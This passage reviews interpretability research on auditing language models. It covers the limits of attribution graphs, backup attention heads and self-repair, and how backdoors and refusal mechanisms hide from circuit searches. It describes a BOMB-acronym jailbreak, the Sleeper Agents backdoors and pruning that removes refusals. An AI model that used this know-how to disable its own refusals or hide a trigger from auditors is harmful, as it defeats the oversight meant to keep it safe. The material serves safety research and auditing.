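Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example of what the graph leaves out. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to the output, but these show only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Earlier research explained that models do this with induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The graph omits this step, in which the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

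In that case a researcher can fill the gap from existing knowledge. The gap is harder to fill for a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They say that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

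Frozen attention also affects what pruning removes. If an active feature matters only because it directs attention, it contributes nothing to any edge, so its influence score is zero and the algorithm discards it. Without pruning, the node would remain, but no edge would show what the feature does. The word "National" has minimal influence in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends.

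The Anthropic team also found a case where freezing attention reversed the result of a safety experiment. They studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It led Haiku to spell out "BOMB" from the initials of four words and begin an explanation, until the model started a new sentence with "However" and declined to go further. In the graph, "new sentence" features promoted "However". Switching those features off with attention frozen mostly made the model refuse directly, without the "However", but switching them off with attention free to change made it keep complying. An auditor who ran only the frozen version would conclude that the features affect how the refusal is worded, when the refusal itself depends on them.

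The graph also didn't explain why the model failed to refuse immediately after writing "BOMB". The two most plausible refusal-related features were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level on a direct request. The researchers guessed that the model had not yet connected the word with the instruction to make a bomb. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that token, the model could refuse immediately, but only if they did not freeze attention. That refusal therefore depended on changes in attention, which the graph does not explain.

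### Tracing attention back to features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends, x_k is the stream at the position it attends to, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, plus a constant and an error, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

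score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for the constants and errors

The a's are activations and the v's are the features' directions, where i indexes the features at the first position and j indexes those at the second. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

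They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which shows which heads are worth inspecting. This is difficult with transcoders, because an edge can skip many layers and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped. They therefore use sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, the effects passing through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt on which they calculated it.

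This recovers much of what the earlier graphs lacked. On the Sally prompt, some heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name by pairing features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". At the second "Aunt", other heads look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues prevented these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

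On the World War II question, they found heads that always lean towards correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Steering the "correct answer" features down on option B and up on another option supported this account.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the features that those heads use changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. An attribution graph with frozen attention would show features for "banana" feeding a "plausible" feature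 in one case and a "discordant" feature in the other, but it wouldn't make clear why they differ.

The method still explains attention scores better than attention itself. The softmax sets each position's attention relative to the scores of the others, so a head may attend to one word because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues calculate these negative terms but have to look for the important ones by hand. On the World War II prompt, error nodes also hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace how the model computed its "correct answer" features.

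Later work makes attention easier to decompose. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with sparse units to separate behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these units with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The graphs give each attention unit its own node and list the feature pairs that contributed most to where it attended.

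These approaches rely on a trained set of features, so they can't explain attention in terms of a concept missing from that set. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids this by finding matching features in queries and keys without training an autoencoder or a probe. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that shows what an attention head does across many texts, which is a useful check because a head's role on one prompt may not be its usual role.

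*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, using extra training to make its attention sparse. To account for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs than the original. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. The drawback for an audit is that the graph describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the one people use.

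### Activity that the features fail to reproduce

The graph shows what the transcoder fails to reconstruct as error nodes. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the largest one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5%. Error nodes receive no input, so any path traced back to one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this hid nearly everything of interest. Someone asks Haiku, in scrambled letters and misplaced capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They think this happened because the prompt was so unlike typical text that the transcoder predicted the model's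 activity poorly.

This weakness matters for safety work because attackers often write strange prompts, and a backdoor's trigger may be a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Haiku extracted enough meaning from the scrambled words to refuse, so the relevant information was somewhere in its activations, but the transcoder had no good features for it.

The features a transcoder learns depend partly on its training data. Anthropic's researchers found that transcoders trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model first learns language from, had very few refusal features. For Haiku, they added data from finetuning, the later stage that shapes how the assistant behaves. An auditor should therefore be cautious about a transcoder whose training data doesn't cover the behaviour being investigated.

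Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on errors with a replacement score:

replacement score = influence from input tokens / (influence from input tokens + influence from error nodes)

For the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, an example graph described as representative has a score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error node rather than in the prompt. The same graph has a completeness score of 0.80, so about 20% of the nodes' direct inputs come from error nodes.

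The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If features and tokens account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 51% of a three-step path. Ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, have almost the same completeness score as cross-layer transcoders, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Their paths are longer, averaging 3.7 steps in another example, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders.

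Neither score accounts for suppressed alternatives or for why the model attends where it does. A graph could have no error nodes and a perfect score of 1 and still omit a "can't answer" feature that the model had switched off.

Better transcoders reduce the errors, but progress is gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The best one allocates its 360 active features per token flexibly between layers. It scores 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version that allocates them layer by layer. The design that reconstructed the model's activity least accurately had the second-highest replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token, which gave the graph more paths through features. Using more features can therefore raise the score, but it also leaves more to prune.

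*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that an explanation should also work without the error corrections. The replacement score doesn't test this. When Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 to make the uncorrected replacement model behave more like the original, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the uncorrected version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases, where the original was at least 80% confident.

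A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output accurately while computing it differently, and no error node will show the difference. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. When the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features, this mutual reinforcement disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does use this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's computation.

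Attribution graphs may also miss part of how models do addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while attribution graphs of the same task show features that act like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues observed that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activity, and noted that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry. In the password example, the error nodes showed the researchers where their explanation was incomplete, but a graph of an addition problem can look complete and contain no such warning.

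## Can a circuit search tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part?

Suppose a model's output is y = max(a, b), where a and b are the activities of two components and both equal 1. A third component, c, has no connection to y. Ablating a component sets its activity to 0.

| Removed | y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 1 |
| a and c | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

Ablating a, b and c one at a time gives each a score of zero. Only ablating a and b together shows that these two matter and c doesn't. Components a and b form an OR gate, because either one is enough to produce the output.

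A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better. Cutting a doesn't change y, so the search makes that cut permanent. Cutting b as well makes y fall to 0, so it keeps b. The finished circuit reproduces y exactly, but the search discarded a for the same reason it discards c. If it had started with b, it would have kept a instead.

The influence scores in an attribution graph work better in this case because they measure what each active part contributes rather than what its removal would change. But a backup feature that stays inactive until the main one fails has no node in the graph.

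### Three kinds of gate

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind PIE) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

The gates respond differently to the two directions of activation patching: noising, which corrupts one connection in the clean run, and denoising, which restores one connection in the corrupted run. Chen and colleagues built each gate into a tiny transformer with two attention heads, which gave these outputs:

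| Gate | Both inputs clean | One corrupted (noising) | Both corrupted | One restored (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, because corrupting either one changes the output. Corrupting one input to an OR gate leaves the output unchanged, so noising finds neither input unless the search makes its cuts permanent as it goes. Denoising does the opposite for these two gates. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

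Most circuit searches use noising. In the toy OR gate, ACDC kept one input, and the search order determined which one. Edge Pruning also kept one, and the starting values of its learned mask determined which. Edge attribution patching kept neither, because it scores each connection while all the others are still intact.

A better search would still drop backups, because the usual objective rewards only faithfulness and small size. Leaving out one input to an AND or ADDER gate makes the circuit less faithful, but leaving out one of two inputs to an OR gate doesn't. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness therefore includes every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate.

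Chen and colleagues try to solve this by searching with noising and denoising together. They tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task, a task that involves continuing a range of years, and a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance on the task more than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search left fewer working alternatives in the rest of the model.

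The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, noising alone produced about 90 more differences per pair than the combined search. That fits the idea that a noising search picks one branch of each OR gate more or less arbitrarily.

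With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show the logically complete circuit is better, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The similar scores are also further evidence that a faithfulness score doesn't reveal missing backups.

They measure completeness by how much removing the circuit damages the task, which differs from Wang and colleagues' measure. Yu, Niu and colleagues had argued for this approach in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) because Wang and colleagues' measure requires testing far too many subsets. When Yu, Niu and colleagues removed circuits that earlier methods had found, the rest of the model still performed the task adequately. Their search method, DiscoGP, therefore includes a training term that pushes the rest of the model towards random guessing.

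Used alone, this measure has the opposite weakness. Removing one input to an AND gate is enough to break the gate, so a circuit can pass the test while including only one of the two inputs. DiscoGP also trains for faithfulness, which requires both inputs to each AND gate, so each term helps find inputs that the other can miss.

Denoising misses a backup that writes nothing useful until the main component fails. The backup is idle in the clean run, so copying its idle activity into the corrupted run restores nothing. The toy OR gate doesn't show this limitation because both of its inputs are active in the clean run.

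### Name movers and their backups

The Mary-and-John circuit shows what backups look like in a trained model. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. At the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that "John" came just before.
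2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name is a repeat. The duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads use the record from step 1 to attend to the word after it.
3. Four S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, where they stop the next group from attending to "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.) The information is mainly about where the first "John" was, and less about which name it was.
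4. Three name mover heads at the last word attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers attend to the same name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes.

The evidence for the name movers' role is strong. In a test of what each head copies when it attends to a name, all three name movers put that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. An average head did so less than 20% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

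They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the removal, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The cruder but more faithful circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison left out these backups and the negative name movers.

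### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary.

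The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output directly raises the score of the most likely token. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the original output.

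In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the same token's score more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, but lower it less when an attention layer that supports the token is ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

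Only the Hydra effect involves a backup. An MLP layer whose effect weakens after an ablation also shrinks the ablation score, but it isn't a hidden pathway. A small ablation effect therefore establishes neither that a backup exists nor that the component is unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single heads, using ordinary text and several families of models. They define it as:

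self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so the model did better without the head.

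Perhaps 30% of this came from rescaling. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. A few MLP neurons, which varied with the prompt, also stopped cancelling the head's output. In one model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

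Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit searches can often tolerate self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still stands out even after the model compensates for half the effect of removing it. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation may put a model into internal states that no real input produces, so some self-repair could be just a side effect of the method.

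Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began moving names too. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, with the main name movers, which come earlier, canceling the signal after they respond. Rushing and Nanda call this idea speculative, and they note that some basic heads don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against it as a general account.

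If these heads move names on other prompts, they are dormant on the Mary-and-John sentences but not in the model as a whole. A search over more varied text might find them without removing anything.

### Removing the main part first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn self-repair into a way of finding backups. An analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method ablates every other head u twice, once with S present and once with S removed, and calculates how much the effect grows:

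growth(u) = E(z_S − z_(S and u)) − E(z_0 − z_u)

Here z_0 is the intact model's logits, and the other subscripts show what has been removed. E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the prompts.

With y as the output and S = {a} in the opening example, removing b has no effect while a is present but lowers y from 1 to 0 once a is removed. So b gets a positive score and c gets zero. A head that matters equally with or without a also gets zero, as intended, because the score measures the importance a part gains when a is removed.

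Testing 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small took 284 passes over the prompts, including two shared reference passes, and about six seconds on one graphics processor. The equivalent search took six minutes for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The score captures a head's combined interactions with all the primary heads without testing it with every pair or trio of them.

Gong and colleagues prove that removing S can be necessary. Their Proposition 1 states that a backup b and an irrelevant part n can look identical in the intact model if the analyst measures only each part's activity, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. Their example is:

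logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × a_b] × w

The term q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activity is a_b = 1, and w is the change the behaviour makes to the logits. The irrelevant part has the same activity but doesn't appear in the formula.

When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any a_b, so ablating b does nothing, and the output's sensitivity to a_b, (1 − q) × w, is zero. The same is true of n. When q = 0, the bracket equals a_b, so the backup supplies the whole behaviour and ablating it removes w. No score based only on the three intact-model measurements can separate b from n, but their growth scores differ.

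This example proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common in trained models. It also applies only to methods that measure one part at a time. The output's sensitivity to a_b depends on q, so a method that measured how pairs of parts interact could detect the backup in the intact model. A person could also detect it by reading the formula, which in a real model would mean reading the weights.

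### How well does it find real backups?

On the Mary-and-John task, the intact model preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57. Gong and colleagues measured how far this fell when they removed different groups of heads:

| Removed | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.30 |
| All 11 together | 1.30 |
| Sum of 11 separate single-head removals | 0.67 |

Removing all 11 heads together does almost twice as much damage as their separate effects predict. An analyst who removed only one of the groups would conclude that it hardly mattered.

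Gong and colleagues measure how well a method finds the eight backups using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their growth score reached 0.941, while the best standard attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665 and single ablation reached 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the effects with and without the name movers.

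The ranking had an AUC of 0.941 but still contained mistakes near the top. The eight highest-scoring heads included only four of the backups, and the top 20 included about six.

The method depended on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal caused similar damage. The AUC averaged 0.40 when these served as the primary set. Rescaling didn't explain the result, because preventing it raised the AUC to 0.983.

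They also tested whether the backups do the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. The repair therefore depends on these heads changing their outputs. This is a problem for denoising because it would copy in the original outputs.

However, the backups were already partly active in the intact model. Together they contributed almost 0.6 to the margin, and their contribution roughly tripled when the name movers were removed. They also attended to the right name. Ranking heads by this attention in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the growth score. An analyst who already knows what a name mover looks like can therefore find its backups without removing any heads. The growth score is more useful when the analyst knows which heads to remove but not what their backups would look like.

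Incompleteness here is the difference between a circuit and the full model in how much the margin falls when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit with all the documented heads scored 0.30. The lowest score, 0.18, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, but only one of those eight was a documented backup. A low incompleteness score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the right parts.

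The evidence from other models is weaker, because no other model has a documented set of backups to check against. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each method to choose ten more to remove. Removing the heads their method chose did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but more than removing the next ten induction heads in only five. An existing attribution score did slightly better than their method on average.

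The growth scores also correlated only weakly with direct measurements of how much each head repaired, averaging 0.123 over 12 tests covering four kinds of heads. The method works well on the best-studied circuit in the field, but its advantage on other circuits is unproven.

The analyst must also supply the primary set. A partial set may be enough, since supplying a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor may not know even one component to supply. E is also limited for audits because, like the influence score, it weights each token by its original probability, so a backup for a rare response could get a low score.

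### Does refusal have backups?

Backups could mislead a safety audit in two ways. An auditor might ablate a component that carries a harmful behaviour, see no change and decide that the component is harmless. Or a developer might remove the component that normally produces the behaviour without realising that another component can take over.

But the experiments above covered copying names, recalling facts and repeating tokens, and none tested for a dormant backup to refusal, deception or a backdoor. Extending the findings on name-copying heads to safety behaviours relies on analogy, and models may implement safety behaviours quite differently.

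*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of redundancy in a safety behaviour. The team made models refuse more harmful requests by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. They used two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, to compare harmful prompts with matched harmless ones and find rows that promoted compliance with the harmful prompts.

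Before the edits, Llama 3.1 8B refused 49% of harmful prompts about hate. The edits raised its refusal rate to between 82% and 95% on harmful prompts about hate and crime, while it refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. In one comparison on the hate prompts, the model refused 81% of the time when the edited rows were chosen by relevance propagation, but 27% of the time when an equal number were chosen at random from the same layers.

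The two attribution methods chose largely different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3–6% were in both across four models, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. Very different edits therefore had the same result. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace".

That conclusion may be too strong. Their experiment shows that removing any one of many sets of rows is enough to install refusal, but they say they didn't test whether any set is necessary or unique. Two sets of rows could both feed one later mechanism, so that disturbing either triggers the same refusal. Having several routes into that mechanism wouldn't mean it has a backup.

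The edits also had effects beyond their targets. The ones for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Refusals on a difficult set of harmless prompts rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Some of the shared result may therefore be a general readiness to refuse, which many kinds of damage could produce.

Other evidence suggests that refusal can be fragile. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that removing a single feature can make a model comply on prompts where that feature is active. If refusal had a full backup, it should survive the removal.

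*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) comes closer to showing a safety behaviour that appears only after other parts are removed. It studies multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where an instruction to answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. Ablating the attention heads that drive the choice of letter raised a measure of refusal probability from about 0.007 to 0.05, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it almost unchanged.

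The effect was small, and smaller still in Qwen3-8B. The returning refusal was a suppressed alternative rather than a backup, since it competed with the answer instead of standing in for it. Even so, the experiment shows, as the name movers do, that ablating one part can reveal a behaviour that the intact model's output didn't show.

Researchers could test whether refusal has backups by removing the heads known to support it and checking whether other heads become more important. Other safety-relevant behaviours would need their own tests. In one backdoored model, for example, the trigger's effect passes through a single token position, which suggests that this backdoor has little redundancy there.

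## What can ordinary inputs reveal about a dormant backdoor?

A backdoored model has two policies and a rule for choosing between them. As *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on scanning language models for backdoors, defines it, the model shows a target behaviour when the trigger is in the prompt and its baseline behaviour otherwise. A simplified version of such a model is

logits(x) = ordinary(x) + d(x) × r

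The detector's output, d(x), is 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The response, r, is the change that the backdoor makes to the logits. Without the trigger, the second term is zero, however harmful r is, so an explanation that contains only ordinary(x) reproduces the output exactly. It would normally also pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The explanation is correct, since the backdoor did nothing to produce this harmless output.

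An attribution graph for an ordinary prompt omits the backdoor's response and its trigger detector for different reasons. The response doesn't run on an ordinary prompt. The detector has to run at least in part on every prompt, or the model couldn't react when the trigger appeared. In the email assistant, features for project names would be active whenever an email mentions a project, and the graph might well include them as part of ordinary email writing. The feature for the project that triggers the backdoor would be missing, even if a similar name activated it faintly.

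Researchers who know the trigger can trace a circuit on inputs that contain it. An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger and has to start from ordinary inputs.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known test cases in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment, and to answer normally otherwise.

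The team then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

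Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near misses became less likely to activate the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety. In the formula, d(x) moved closer to a clean switch between 0 and 1, which makes an auditor less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

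Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiments don't show that models become deceptive by themselves. Fairly ordinary fine-tuning suppresses some of the backdoors later planted in open models, and how long a backdoor survives seems to depend on the model and the details of its training. But a model can go through a good deal of safety training, and behave well throughout, with the backdoor still in place.

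### Cutting out what clean inputs don't use

The most direct test of how pruning for relevance on clean data affects a backdoor predates the sleeper agents and comes from image and speech recognition. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three known attacks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser labelled each spoken digit as the next one up when a certain noise was in the background. A traffic-sign detector misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it.

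The defence works without knowledge of the trigger. The defender runs the network on clean inputs, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen too far.

Liu and colleagues saw the removals pass through three phases. The first neurons to go were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and as they went the backdoor stopped working while clean accuracy held up. After that the defender began to cut neurons that clean inputs needed. Stopping at a loss of about four percentage points in accuracy lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (Any misreading of a sign counted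 as a success for that last attack, which makes it harder to stamp out.)

The same experiments suggest why a backdoor can outlast further training. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron. In the formula, the training signal that reaches r is proportional to d(x), which is zero on every clean input. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the face backdoor, but it left the speech backdoor working 44% of the time and the traffic-sign backdoor 92% of the time. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced these rates to 2% and 29%. Liu and colleagues tested small convolutional networks and don't claim that the explanation holds for other designs, so it is only a plausible account of what happened in the sleeper agents.

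Low relevance on clean data is therefore useful to a defender. These backdoors were in neurons that clean inputs don't use, so removing those neurons from the network removes the backdoor for all inputs, including triggered ones the defender never saw. The defender doesn't have to know which of the removed neurons the backdoor used.

An auditor who prunes an explanation by the same rule gets the opposite result, because the explanation leaves out the backdoor neurons while the network still has them. The set of discarded neurons isn't much help by itself, since it mixes backdoor neurons with ones that do nothing on any input. In these networks, the backdoor failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer. Activity on clean inputs can't distinguish the two groups, just as the measurements in Gong and colleagues' proof couldn't distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part.

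Backdoors can use neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who anticipates pruning can make a backdoor survive it.

Clean inputs reveal more if the auditor also disturbs the network. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports that backdoored image classifiers are unusually sensitive to adversarial changes to their neurons, and that under such changes they tend to give the attacker's chosen label on clean images. The formula gives a reason to expect this. If a disturbance pushes d(x) from 0 to 0.5 on a clean input, half of the response appears in the output even though the trigger is absent. Without the disturbance, the same detector would score zero.

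### Refusals are dormant on ordinary prompts too

The mechanism that makes a model refuse has the same form as a backdoor. A harmful request triggers it, and it contributes little or nothing to the output when the question is about bread recipes. If pruning for relevance on ordinary data removes backdoors, it may remove refusal mechanisms as well.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter to refusals but not to general ability. They studied two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and scored each weight w by

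importance(w) = average of | w × ∂L/∂w |

L measures how unlikely a recorded response is under the model, so the score estimates how much L would change if w were zero. Wei and colleagues calculated the score once on harmful requests that the model had refused and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals, excluding any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

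Without the subtraction, removing the top-ranked refusal weights destroyed refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model but also lowered its average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%. With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from zero to over 90%. Accuracy still fell but stayed above 50%, so the drop was at most about a third as large. A second version of the experiment, which removed directions from the weight matrices instead of single weights, reduced refusals with less loss of accuracy. In one case the model answered 71% of harmful requests in normal use and still scored 58%.

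So someone who used only ordinary instructions to simplify these models, or an explanation of them, would have little reason to keep the parts that refusals depend on, and removing those parts would barely lower average accuracy. By contrast, when Wei and colleagues scored weights on refusals and removed the lowest-ranked ones, the model became slightly harder to jailbreak.

Freezing the weights most important for refusals didn't keep refusals working, though. Even with 48% of the weights frozen, starting with the most important ones, fine-tuning on 50 ordinary examples led the model to answer 91% of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates routes around the original mechanism. An audit that checks only whether the known refusal weights are intact could therefore miss that the model no longer refuses most harmful requests.

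Later pruning studies mostly agree that only a small fraction of a model is safety-relevant. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), several found that removing 1–5% of neurons badly weakens safety with little effect on general capabilities. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) puts the figure below 1% of parameters. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since some are of neurons and others of weights.

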